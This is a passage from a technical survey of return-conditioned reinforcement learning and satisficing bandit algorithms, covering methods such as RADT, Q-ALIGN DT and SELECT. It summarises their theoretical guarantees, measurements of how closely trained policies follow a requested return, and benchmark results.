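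Unusual requests can require an enormous amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task with H steps in which a request that leads to the better first action requires on the order of 10^(H/2) samples, or 10 billion for 20 steps. Methods like Q-learning can combine what they learn about individual steps, so they don't need to see a complete episode with a high return. The example matters less for someone with a modest target, because the ideal policy would still collect the amount requested, even though it would tend to take the worse first action.

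A policy that can't combine episodes can also meet fewer requests. Suppose some recorded shopping trips start at home and end with one pack of apples, while others start at the market and end with two packs. A request for two packs starting from home matches no recorded trip, although the recorded steps together show how to fulfill it. Combining parts of different episodes is called stitching.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Free from Bellman Completeness* that the problem can remain even if the environment is deterministic and the data include every action in every state. For any return-conditioned method that uses only the current state and return-to-go, there is such a task, with each reward at most 1, where the method falls short by at least 1/2 when given the highest attainable return as its target. This happens because the labels give only sums of future rewards, so two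 tasks with different individual rewards can produce exactly the same labeled data, and the method can't distinguish them.

The same paper also describes an advantage of the method in one family of deterministic tasks. A small network of fixed size can represent the best return-conditioned policy, whereas a Q-learning network of the same type has to grow in proportion to the number of states to meet the usual conditions for success. This advantage depends on having an optimal episode in the data.

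Zhou and colleagues propose filling the gaps with a learned model of the environment. They sample artificial episodes from the model and train the return-conditioned policy on them. This should widen the range of targets a user can request, though errors in the model could make some episodes unrealistic.

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) have the agent request the highest return-to-go that the data contain for its current state, instead of subtracting rewards from an earlier request. They prove that in deterministic tasks this does at least as well as any policy that keeps subtracting. But it makes the agent close to a maximizer again, with no target for the user to set. It can also do badly when outcomes depend on luck. In the example from Yang and colleagues, the agent would request 100 and earn 1 on average.

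### Training again on the results

An agent can also collect new episodes with its return-conditioned policy and train on those. In the gambling example, this gradually removes the lucky gambles. With a target return of 1, the policy gambles a third of the time after the first round of training, a fifth after the second and a ninth after the third. Its average return rises from −0.17 to 0.30 and then 0.61.

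*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) explains why this helps. It studies a general procedure: choose a success event, keep the episodes in which it occurred, and imitate their actions. Language-model developers do this when they fine-tune a model on its own successful answers. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. It also assumes that success is possible from every state, and that the state contains all the information the agents in the data used to choose their actions.

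Under these assumptions, imitating success never lowers the probability of success. Russo proves that it is the exact solution to an optimization problem: improve the policy as much as possible, by a first-order estimate, without moving more than a certain distance from the data. The distance measure is the chi-squared divergence, which heavily penalizes actions that were rare in the data. The data themselves determine how far the policy moves. In each state, the relative improvement from choosing one action by the new policy equals

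(standard deviation of Q / mean of Q)²,

where Q is each action's probability of success, and the mean and standard deviation weight the actions by their frequency in the data.

In the gambling example, suppose success means a return of exactly 1. The safe action succeeds with probability 1 and the gamble with probability 0.5, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The formula then gives 1/9, so the probability of success rises by a ninth, from 0.75 to 0.83. Training barely changes the policy when the actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of training raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, although always taking the better action would give 50.5%.

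The guarantee covers the probability of the chosen event, not the average return. Suppose the data contain the sure 10 and the 1% chance of 100 equally often. Training on the episodes that returned 100 doubles the probability of getting 100, from 0.5% to 1%, but lowers the average return from 5.5 to 1. Russo finds the same pattern when success means exceeding a threshold. In a simulated choice among 100 actions, moderately high thresholds improved the average return, but very high ones favored volatile actions and lowered the average.

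Training a return-conditioned policy is thus a cautious step toward maximizing the probability of the requested return. Each additional round moves the policy further in that direction, and the original data constrain it less. Someone who values that constraint has a reason to stop after one round.

In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that over many rounds in deterministic environments, the policies converge to optimal ones, which fulfill each command as reliably as possible. After any fixed number of rounds, sufficiently little randomness in the environment causes only a small loss. For unlimited rounds, they prove similar results in two special cases: when the starting states meet a certain condition, and when the deterministic environment has a unique optimal policy.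 The results hold more generally if the designer mixes some random behavior into the policy after every round.

In environments that are already random, the agent's success can jump when the transition probabilities change by an arbitrarily small amount. All these results are for environments with finitely many states and actions, and they leave out errors from limited data and neural networks.

### Taking luck out of the request

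The luck problem comes from labeling episodes with returns that the agent did not fully control. Schmidhuber already suggested using expected returns in random environments, and Paster and colleagues developed a way to estimate them from recorded episodes. Their method, ESPER, has three stages:

1. A network sorts the episodes into clusters. Training favors clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help predict how the environment responds.
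2. A second network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy trains on these averages instead of the returns of individual episodes.

In the gambling example, one cluster would contain all the safe choices, with an average return of 1. The other would contain all the gambles, both won and lost, with an average return of −2.5. A policy asked for 1 would then always take the safe action, and if asked for −2.5 it would always gamble and get that return on average. ESPER replaces the return of a single episode with the expected return, which SatisfIA's planner also controls. The planner could also reach a target of −1 by randomizing between the two actions, but neither cluster has that average.

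Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which the agent wins by creating a tile worth 128. At its best setting, ESPER won 81% of games, compared with 57% for a Decision Transformer and 70% for a strong value-based method. The Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with a twentieth as many, as one would expect if luck was the problem.

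ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and its first stage can be sensitive to training settings. The same data can be clustered in many ways, so results can vary between runs. Yang and colleagues object that the method accounts for random changes of state but not for random rewards, and that clusters with the same average return can contain very different behavior. For example, always getting 10 and flipping a coin for 0 or 20 would have the same label, so a user who asks for 10 could get either one, or a mixture.

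Dichotomy of Control gives the policy a variable z as input instead of the return. A network computes z as a summary of the rest of each recorded episode. This summary may contain information about the agent's later actions, but once the history and the current action are known, it must not add any information about the next reward or the next state. A separate network estimates V(z), the average return for each z. To act, the agent samples many values of z and uses the one with the highest V(z).

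Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true expected return equals V(z) if the summaries meet this condition exactly, the networks fit perfectly, and rewards and transitions in the data match those in the environment. In practice, training only penalizes violations of the condition. The method also can't stitch episodes together.

Yang and colleagues pick the summary z with the highest V(z). A user with a target return could instead pick one whose V(z) is close to the target, using a secondary criterion to choose among several such summaries, though they did not test this.

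## How closely trained models follow a requested return

The theory of return-conditioned policies mostly describes perfectly fitted models, so researchers have to measure how well a trained network follows a requested return. Chen and colleagues reported that the Decision Transformer's returns "almost perfectly match" the requested ones in Pong and in two simulated robot tasks. In Seaquest, another Atari game, a high request produced returns above any in the data. They showed these results in graphs and did not report the error as a number. Later tests that calculated the error found that it was large in many tasks, including Pong.

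### Measuring the error

The usual test runs a trained policy many times with each of several target returns and averages the differences between the requested and obtained returns. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) leave out the lowest and highest 5% of returns in the training data and space seven targets evenly over the remaining range. They rescale returns so that the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100, and measure the average absolute error. On this scale, a policy that always obtained a return of 50 would have an error of 28.6.

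Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, use at least 32 targets per task and scale returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For each target, they average the returns of 30 episodes and subtract the target. The error is the root mean square of these differences. A policy that always scored 50 would have an error of 28.9. Because they average the episodes first, their test measures how close the expected return is to the target, while Tanaka and colleagues want the return of each episode to be close to it.

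Both papers use D4RL, a standard collection of recorded episodes in which simulated robots such as HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d learn to run. The "medium" data come from a partly trained agent, "medium-replay" contains episodes from such an agent's training, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert episodes.

Ordinary benchmark scores don't measure whether a policy follows requests. Researchers generally request more than the highest return theoretically possible and report what the policy achieves, as *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains. A policy that ignored its request and always did its best would get an excellent score. QT, a model trained partly to choose actions with high estimated values, comes close to doing this. On the medium-expert data for Walker2d, it scores 112.6 when asked for a very high return, compared with 108.1 for the Decision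 Transformer. But in Yang and Zhang's test its error is 63.7, about what a policy that always scored 107 would have, compared with 18.9 for the Decision Transformer.

### Three kinds of failure

A large average error can come from a policy that ignores the request, misses it by a constant amount, or fails on requests outside the range of the training data. Changing the request won't help if the policy ignores it, but if the return is always 15 points too high, the user can ask for 35 to get 50.

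Failures are harder to predict when the requested return is outside the range of the training data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), training puts no constraint on what a policy does when asked for a return far above any it has seen. The policy might level off at the best return it has learned to produce, or it might break down. Checking the initial request against the data does not fully prevent out-of-range targets, because the remaining target can leave the range during an episode. In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026), which uses a Decision Transformer to clear traffic for emergency vehicles, this happened in fewer than 2% of episodes, even with extreme requests. The paper warns that it may be more common on larger or irregular road networks.

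### Giving the request more influence

Tanaka and colleagues investigated why the Decision Transformer misses its targets. They trained it on medium-replay data for Ant, a four-legged robot. Whatever the target, the robot kept collecting reward at the same rate after it had met the request, so the remaining target fell almost in a straight line and ended far below zero.

A transformer combines its inputs by attention, a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. In the first layer, the weights behind each action went mostly to past states, and very little went to the requested returns. Low weights in one layer don't prove that the model ignores an input, so the stronger evidence comes from changing the architecture. Their model, RADT, processes the returns separately from the states and actions and brings them back in two ways:

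- One component applies attention to the sequence of requested returns alone. The weights still add up to 1, so they can't all go to states. The model then adds the result to its features for states and actions.
- The other component uses the request at each step to calculate a scale and a shift, which it applies to the features for the state and action at that step.

According to the paper's detailed results, the changes reduced the average error by 44.6% on the robot tasks and 65.5% on four Atari games. The introduction instead gives reductions of 54.9% and 34.4%, which are close to the shares of the error that remained. Much of the Atari reduction came from the game Qbert, where the error fell from 184 to 41. In each of the other three games, it fell by about half.

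On the medium-replay robot data, the scale and shift reduced error more than the separate attention did. Removing the scale and shift nearly tripled the error for Ant, while removing the separate attention raised it by about a quarter. In Atari, the separate attention mattered at least as much as the scale and shift. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the latest requested return through a similar scale and shift. Their score on the medium data for Hopper rose from 68.3 to 99.4, but they did not test whether requesting lower returns produces lower returns.

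Architecture can't make up for data with little variety. For HalfCheetah, the errors were:

| Training data | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Medium-expert | 17.0 | 10.6 |
| Medium | 36.9 | 36.3 |

On the medium data, both models did worse than a policy that always returned 50. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely uneven distribution of returns in those data.

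RADT may also be accurate only within the range of returns in its training data. Yang and Zhang retrained it on the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah and requested scores up to 100, although its best reported score with these data is about 41. Its error was 50.2, the largest of the six models they compared. If it had matched every requested score up to 41 and stayed at 41 for higher requests, its error would have been 26. Unless something went wrong in the retraining, high requests must have made it perform far below its best.

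### Putting requests in the right order

Yang and Zhang's own model, Q-ALIGN DT, changes the training objective. The model still learns to imitate recorded actions, but a second network, the critic, estimates the value of each action it proposes. The method shifts the requested return by a random amount and compares the critic's values for the two resulting actions. If the higher request leads to the action with the lower value, the model gets a penalty equal to the difference. For example, if a request for 50 leads to an action worth 30 and a request for 60 leads to one worth 28, the penalty is 2. If the second action were worth 30.1, there would be no penalty.

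The critic learns along with the policy. Its training assumes that the policy will receive a somewhat higher request at the next step, so its estimates reflect better behavior than the average in the data. When Yang and Zhang stopped updating the critic after its initial training, the error on the medium data rose from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the increase came from low requests, where the robot often fell over within the first few steps.

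The full method had the lowest average error across nine datasets, though RADT was more accurate on two of the three Hopper datasets:

| Data | Decision Transformer | RADT | QT | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.4 | 6.5 | 39.7 | 10.1 |
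| Average of all nine | 21.4 | 18.6 | 34.2 | 9.0 |

Yang and Zhang's graphs show that most earlier models hardly respond to requests on HalfCheetah. The error figures alone would not prove this, because they include requests that no model could meet. For example, the Decision Transformer's best score on the medium data is 42.6. Its error would be 25.1 if it followed every request up to that score and scored 42.6 on all higher ones, and 29.8 if it scored 42.6 on every request. The same calculation suggests that Q-ALIGN DT follows requests closely up to its best score on these data, 65.3. A policy that followed requests perfectly up to that score would still have an error of 11.8, compared with Q-ALIGN DT's 12.4 in the table.

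### What the right order secures

The penalty never compares an action's value with the request. A policy that turned requests for 20, 50 and 80 into returns of 60, 61 and 62 would avoid the penalty because the order is right, and so would a policy that ignored its request. The random shifts for HalfCheetah also have a standard deviation of 15,000 points, while the whole range from a random policy to an expert is about 12,400, so the penalty often compares an ordinary request with an extreme one. The accuracy at ordinary requests has to come from combining the penalty with imitation, which ties each request to actions that produced that return in the data.

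Yang and Zhang base their theoretical explanation on the limited-data bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, which shrinks as the number of possible policies falls. With 10 possible requests and 10 actions in a state, there are 10 billion ways to assign actions to requests, but only 92,378 keep the values in order. But the bound depends on the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of policies, so this reduction lowers it by only about 16%.

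If higher requests always produce higher returns, a user can correct for a model that consistently misses the requested return, because a few trial runs are enough to find the request that gives the desired result. Yang and Zhang did this in a velocity-tracking task. They took models trained to make HalfCheetah run fast and made it run at given speeds between 0 and 3 by changing only the requested return. They tried 40 requests each for the lowest and highest speeds, kept the best, and interpolated for the speeds in between.

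The score in this task is the negative of the total deviation from the target speed over 200 steps, minus a small penalty for effort. Q-ALIGN DT scored −142, an average deviation of at most about 0.7 per step. The other return-conditioned models scored between −755 and −1,299 with the same procedure. Of the methods trained on the velocity task itself, two scored −122 and −274, and a third scored −39 using short expert demonstrations. Yang and Zhang call their result zero-shot transfer, although choosing the requests required trials in the new task. With five trial requests instead of 40, Q-ALIGN DT's score fell only to −159. At higher target speeds, from 4 to 10, Q-ALIGN DT was the best on average, but RADT did better at 6, 7 and 8.

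### A very large request produces a maximizer

Yang and Zhang also prove that as the request grows without limit, Q-ALIGN DT chooses the action with the highest estimated value in every state. The proof assumes a fixed critic, data that include every action in every state, and a policy that fully minimizes its training loss. If a request is higher than every return in the data, the data contain no actions to imitate, so the penalty alone determines the policy's choice. To avoid the penalty, the policy must choose an action with an estimated value at least as high as those of the actions for all lower requests. Those actions include every action in the data, so the policy must choose the one with the highest estimated value.

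They present this as an advantage, since the policy behaves sensibly where others might fail. For someone who wants a restrained agent, it means the restraint depends entirely on the number the user enters. If the requested return is large enough, the policy maximizes the critic's estimates and can exploit their errors, as any maximizer can.

### Checking actions before taking them

*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* adds a check while the policy is running. Its model, Doctor, generates actions for many target returns close to the requested one. A learned verifier then estimates each action's value, and the agent takes the action whose estimate is closest to the requested return. This resembles DηN's comparison of returns with a target, but the verifier predicts only an average return and evaluates only the proposed actions.

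Doctor was tested on the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d after the episodes with the highest returns were removed. This left gaps in the data and made some targets higher than any remaining return. In the graphs, Doctor stays closer to the requested returns than the Decision Transformer and a second sequence model, even when the target is near or above the highest remaining return.

In a separate test on the complete medium data, they switched off the verifier:

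| Robot | Error without the verifier | Error with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 26.2 | 16.2 |
| Hopper | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Walker2d | 28.6 | 12.0 |

Each figure is an average over only three training runs, and the difference for Hopper is smaller than the reported uncertainty. The check takes little time because the model processes all the candidates at once.

The paper proves that the gap between the target and the chosen action's value is at most the gap for the closest candidate plus twice the verifier's largest error. If the target is 50, the closest candidate is worth 48 and the verifier is off by at most 3, the chosen action misses by at most 8. Adding candidates reduces only the closest candidate's gap. The guarantee covers a single decision, and errors can add up over an episode. If the target is above every candidate's value, Doctor takes the action with the highest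 estimated value, so it also becomes a maximizer.

Doctor's definition of value can lead to extreme behavior at moderate targets too. The theory defines an action's value as the expected return if the agent does as well as possible afterward. In the earlier task of buying zero or one apple a day for 100 days, suppose the target is 50. On the first day, buying an apple is worth 100 and buying nothing is worth 99. Because 99 is closer to 50, the agent buys nothing. It continues this way for 50 days, until it can reach the target only by buying an apple on every remaining day. Doctor's learned verifier only approximates these values, and its candidates might not always include both actions, so the real behavior could be milder.

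### Tests in which chance matters

The robot tasks are close to deterministic, which avoids the luck problem described in the previous section. The Doctor paper also tests its method in EpiCare, a simulated clinic where treatments can randomly lead to recovery or to a serious adverse event. When asked for 40% of the highest return in the data, Doctor achieved a return 22% higher than plain imitation of the recorded treatments, with 52% fewer adverse events. When asked for 80%, its return was 65% higher than imitation's, with 40% fewer adverse events. The Decision Transformer barely responded to the change in the requested return.

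Doubling the requested return raised Doctor's actual return by only about 35%, so it can't have met both targets. A clinician could adjust the request to choose between more cautious and more aggressive treatment, but could not rely on the number entered to predict the result.

Experiments with the game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, have produced conflicting results. Paster and colleagues found that a Decision Transformer won 57% of games, but Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary Decision Transformer and their modified version each won 93%. Wang and colleagues' implementation always takes the action the model rates most probable, which may explain part of the difference because it can filter out lucky gambles. In the earlier example, where the data contained equal numbers of safe choices and gambles, a policy that acts this way would always choose the safe action. If gambles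 made up 90% of the data, it would always gamble. The only possible returns in this version of 2048 are 0 and 1, so the win rate doesn't measure how well the policy would follow a request for an intermediate return.

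## Good-enough exploration and satisficing regret

Return-conditioned policies learn from recorded episodes. A learner that starts without data has to try its options to find out what they are worth, and it earns less reward when it tries poor ones. Some learners limit this search by settling on an option once it meets a stated reward level. Researchers have studied these learners mostly in bandits, where the agent repeatedly chooses among the same options, called arms, and each arm gives random rewards around a fixed average.

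### Why ordinary regret keeps growing

The usual score for a bandit learner is its regret, which adds up, over all steps, the gap between the best arm's average reward and that of the arm it chose. Suppose three arms have average rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each pull of the first adds 0.4 to the regret, and each pull of the second adds 0.2.

*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) starts from a result by Lai and Robbins. Any learner that does well on all such problems must pull each inferior arm a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, T. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum is about (2/Δ²) · ln T pulls, where Δ is the gap between the arm's mean reward and the best arm's. The 0.5 arm therefore needs about 12.5 · ln T pulls and the 0.7 arm about 50 · ln T. In the long run,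 regret is at least about 15 · ln T, and making the task ten times longer adds about 35 to that minimum.

The learner can never stop checking the other arms, because the arm that looks best may only have produced lucky rewards so far, and the learner doesn't know how good the best arm is.

### Counting only the shortfall

Satisficing regret replaces the unknown best average with a fixed level S:

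Σ max(S − μ(aₜ), 0),

where μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the arm chosen at step t. With a level of 0.6, only one of the three arms adds anything:

| Arm's average | Ordinary regret per pull | Satisficing regret per pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, prove that a simple learner keeps this sum below a constant, however long the task lasts. It pulls every arm once. After that, if any arm's observed average is at least S, it pulls the arm with the highest average. Otherwise it pulls an arm at random.

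In the example, with the same noise as before, the learner pulls the 0.5 arm for three reasons. It tries the arm once at the start. It also pulls the arm when the arm's observed average is 0.6 or more, which after n pulls has probability at most exp(−n · 0.1²/2). Summing over all n gives at most 200 expected pulls. Finally, the learner may pick the arm at random, but only when every arm's observed average is below 0.6, including that of the 0.9 arm. A similar sum for the 0.9 arm gives at most 22 such pulls. The total is about 223 pulls, each adding 0.1 to the regret, so the expected satisficing regret never exceeds about 22.3.

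The proof requires that the level be strictly below the best average and that the noise not have heavy tails. The random picks also matter, because a learner that explored for a fixed time and then committed to one arm would have a small chance of committing to the wrong one, so its expected regret would grow in proportion to T.

If no arm reaches the level, this learner eventually picks at random forever. A second algorithm, Sat-UCB, avoids this by also calculating an optimistic estimate for each arm, which is the observed average plus a margin that shrinks as the arm is tried more. When all these estimates fall below the level, Sat-UCB behaves like UCB1, a standard maximizing algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. Its satisficing regret in the example is at most about 28, and its ordinary regret grows only logarithmically when no arm reaches the level.

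Michel and colleagues also tested both algorithms on 20 arms with mean rewards from 0 to 0.95 and a satisficing level of 0.8. UCB1 kept returning to arms below that level, so its satisficing regret kept growing, while Sat-UCB soon settled on an arm that met it. In the worst case, a satisficing learner still has to explore every arm, but the amount of exploration no longer depends on the length of the task.

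### Satisfaction and confidence

Reverdy and colleagues had earlier split satisficing into "satisfaction", which means choosing an arm whose average reward is above the level, and "sufficiency", which means being confident enough that it is. An agent with sufficiency parameter δ accepts an arm once it assigns a probability above 1 − δ to the arm being satisfying. Steps at which the agent is this confident add nothing to its regret, even if it is mistaken.

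For any δ above zero, they give an algorithm with bounded regret. It calculates an optimistic estimate for each arm and picks any arm whose estimate reaches the level. With δ = 0.05 and the three arms above, at most about 1,800 pulls of the 0.5 arm can count toward the regret.

For δ = 0, they claimed that regret must grow logarithmically, which contradicts the constant bound. Michel and colleagues traced the mistake to the use of a result for learners that have to find all of the best arms, whereas a satisficing learner needs only one. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2021), in *Correction to “Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems”*, fixed a different error, in the proof of their algorithm's logarithmic upper bound.

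The 2015 paper also considers agents whose goal is for each individual reward, not only the average, to reach a given level. Suppose the level is 0.6. An arm with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1 reaches it 54% of the time. An arm with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.1 reaches it 69% of the time, so it is the better choice. This is the threshold-probability criterion applied to each step, and the agent can treat the problem as a bandit whose reward is 1 when the level is reached and 0 otherwise.

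### Arms just below the level

The constant bounds become very large when an arm lies just below the level. Rejecting an arm that falls short by δ, based on its observed average, takes on the order of 1/δ² pulls, and each pull adds δ to the regret. If the level is 0.6 and an arm averages 0.599, the total regret is on the order of 1,000. A shop that can set any price in a continuous range may have arms arbitrarily close to the level.

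Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, solve this with a method called SELECT. It makes use of any maximizing learner whose average regret per step shrinks over time. If that learner's total regret grows roughly with the square root of time, as is common, round i works as follows:

1. SELECT runs the maximizing learner for 4^i steps and draws one of those steps at random. The arm pulled at that step becomes the candidate.
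2. It pulls the candidate another 4^i times.
3. It calculates a pessimistic estimate, the candidate's observed average minus √(4 · ln n / n), where n counts the pulls in this round's test. It keeps pulling the candidate as long as this estimate is at least S, and otherwise starts the next round.

In round 5, the test begins with 1,024 pulls and a margin of 0.165. With a level of 0.6, the 0.9 arm will normally pass. The 0.7 arm is also good enough but will normally fail, and its next chance to pass is in round 6, when the margin is 0.09. Because of this margin, an arm below the level lasts only about one more step on average once the test begins, no matter how close it is to the level.

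The expected satisficing regret therefore depends on how far the best arm exceeds the level, not on how close the bad arms are. For a finite list of arms, it is roughly the number of arms divided by this gap. If each arm is a point described by d numbers, and nearby points have similar average rewards, the regret is roughly proportional to the gap to the power −(d + 1). Halving the gap doubles the regret for a finite list but multiplies it by eight when d is 2. Feng and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in either case.

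When the level is unattainable, SELECT keeps returning to the maximizing learner for longer and longer runs. Its ordinary regret is then of the same order as that learner's, up to logarithmic factors. In a pricing test based on avocado sales data, SELECT did better than all the other methods, whether or not the level was attainable.

A revised version of the paper adds SELECT-LITE, which also makes very large satisficing regret unlikely in any single run. By contrast, a maximizer with logarithmic expected regret necessarily has a relatively high chance of a very bad run.

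### Changing arms and limited budgets

All these guarantees assume that the arms' averages never change. Suppose a learner has pulled the 0.7 arm a million times when its average drops to 0.5. The observed average can stay above the 0.6 target for another million pulls, adding a total of 100,000 to the satisficing regret.

*On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) proves that a single change at an unknown time is enough to rule out constant regret in general. If the arms' average rewards stay fixed within each of L periods, and at least one arm exceeds the level in each period, the lowest achievable satisficing regret grows as L · log T for any L of two or more. A learner that knew when the changes happen could restart at each one, and its regret would depend only on L. Without that knowledge, it has to distinguish a real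 drop from bad luck at each of the T steps. Constant regret is still possible if one arm is always good enough and no good arm ever turns bad.

Limited resources cause a different problem, because there may be no single arm that reaches the satisficing level within budget. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) studies this setting. Suppose one arm yields a reward of 0.8 and uses one unit per pull, another yields 0.3 and uses nothing, and the budget is half a unit per step. If the satisficing level is 0.5, the second arm's reward is too low, and pulling only the first exhausts the budget halfway through. Choosing between them by a coin toss has an average reward of 0.55 and uses half a unit per step on average. The paper therefore measures satisficing regret by the average reward of the whole lottery over arms.

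Even with a suitable lottery, the learner can run out of resources early through bad luck and then earn nothing. The new version of SELECT therefore keeps part of the budget in reserve. It drops a lottery if a pessimistic estimate of its reward falls below the level or an optimistic limit on its consumption exceeds the budget per step. The expected satisficing regret is again constant if some lottery meets the level within the budget.

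Bandit models don't include the effect of an action on later states. Treating every policy of an MDP as an arm would cover this effect, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and so does the bound. In *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner extend satisficing regret to MDPs directly. They point out that many tasks have plenty of good solutions but none that stands out as the best.

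### Settling when time is short

A learner with little time may earn more reward by settling early for a good-enough action. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) illustrates this with infinitely many arms whose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rewards are noiseless, so one pull reveals an arm's value. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, never pulls the same arm twice because some untried arm is always better. Its average reward therefore stays at 0.5, and with a discount factor γ of 0.99, its discounted regret is 50.

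A learner that settles for the first arm worth at least 0.9 needs ten pulls on average to find one, which adds about 5 to its regret. After that it loses 0.05 per step on average, which adds at most another 5. The total regret is about 10, a fifth of the regret of Thompson sampling.

Their general bound separates these two costs:

regret ≤ D/(1 − γ) + √[ Γ · I / (1 − γ²) ].

D is the average difference in reward between the best arm and the good-enough arm. I is the information needed to identify the good-enough arm, and Γ measures how much reward the learner gives up to get that information. Accepting a larger D usually reduces I. For example, identifying the best of a million equally promising arms takes about 20 bits, while identifying the first arm within 0.1 of the best takes about 4.7 bits, however many arms there are.

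Russo and Van Roy connect satisficing to rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory about how far a message can be compressed if some error is acceptable. Applied to bandits, it gives the least information a learner needs to choose an arm within D of the best on average. A good-enough target chosen by hand may require more information than this minimum, so in *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) the agent computes its own target.

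Their algorithm, satisficing Thompson sampling, also works with noise. At each step, it draws a plausible value for each arm it has tried, based on the evidence so far. It pulls the earliest-tried arm whose drawn value is good enough, or a new arm if none is. In a simulated task with 400 advertisements and 50 steps, each advertisement's reward depended partly on two known features and partly on the advertisement itself. The satisficing version earned 1.21 per step, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling. A satisficing version that ignored the features earned 0.79, so settling early accounted for only part of the gain.

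Russo and Van Roy define satisficing regret as the discounted sum of R* − D − r, where R* is the best arm's average reward and r is the reward received. A surplus at one step offsets a shortfall at another, so satisficing regret differs from ordinary regret only by the constant D/(1 − γ). The same policy minimizes both, so an agent that minimizes satisficing regret is still trying to maximize reward, despite the name.

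### Share of trials times surplus

Risk-sensitive satisficing, or RS, needs neither confidence margins nor random choices. The agent always pulls the arm with the highest value of

I = (n/N) · (observed average − S),

where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm and N is its total number of pulls. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyze this rule, which members of the group developed in earlier work and have since extended to neural networks.

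When every arm's average is below the level, all of these values are negative, and having a smaller share of the trials brings an arm's value closer to zero. Suppose the level is 0.6. One arm has an observed average of 0.55 after 80 pulls, and another has 0.45 after 20. Their values are 0.8 × (−0.05) = −0.04 and 0.2 × (−0.15) = −0.03. The second arm has the higher value, so the agent pulls this less-tried arm despite its lower average.

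Once an arm's average exceeds the level, a larger share raises its value instead of lowering it. Suppose the agent has pulled the 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 arms 5, 30 and 5 times, and the observed averages are accurate. The values are −0.0125, 0.075 and 0.0375, so the agent stays with the 0.7 arm. Each further pull increases that arm's share, so the agent won't return to the 0.9 arm unless a run of poor rewards lowers the 0.7 arm's average. The name comes from similar behavior in animals, which tend to prefer variable food sources when they are not getting enough to eat and reliable ones when they are.

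The rule has another interpretation. Adding S to every value doesn't change which arm is highest, and gives

(1 − n/N) · S + (n/N) · observed average.

This looks like an estimate that starts at the level and moves toward the evidence as the arm's share of trials grows. If the agent stops pulling an arm, the estimate drifts back to the level, even though the agent still has all its data. Shinriki and colleagues simulated two arms with averages of 0.2 and 0.8 and a level of 0.6, where the agent had to alternate between the arms for 100 steps and could then choose freely. By the formula, the estimate for the poor arm should be about 0.4 at step 100 and, if the agent then abandons it, 0.58 at step 1,000. In the simulation, the estimate returned to 0.6 in this way.

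### A level that no arm can reach

This drift becomes a problem when the level is too high, because abandoned arms always end up looking attractive again. Suppose the level is 1.0 and the arms average 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The agent keeps the values I roughly equal, so each arm's share of trials is inversely proportional to its shortfall. The shares settle at about 13%, 22% and 65%. Compared with always pulling the best arm, the agent loses about 0.096 per step, and this loss never shrinks.

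Shinriki and colleagues tested this with eight arms that each gave a reward of either 0 or 1. They drew the arms' success probabilities at random and averaged the results of 1,000 simulations. They measured ordinary regret so that they could include Thompson sampling as a maximizing baseline.

With the level halfway between the averages of the best and second-best arms, RS had lower regret than Sat-UCB+, a simplified version of Sat-UCB that performs better in practice but has no proven constant bound. Softsatisficing, a version of RS that picks arms at random with probabilities inversely proportional to their shortfalls, also had lower regret than Sat-UCB+. With the level at 1.0, the regret of both RS and Softsatisficing grew linearly, and their curves almost coincided. The calculation above predicts this, since both methods end up dividing their pulls in the same proportions. A version of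 RS that lowers its level in response to the evidence had lower regret than Sat-UCB+ even when its level started at 1.0.

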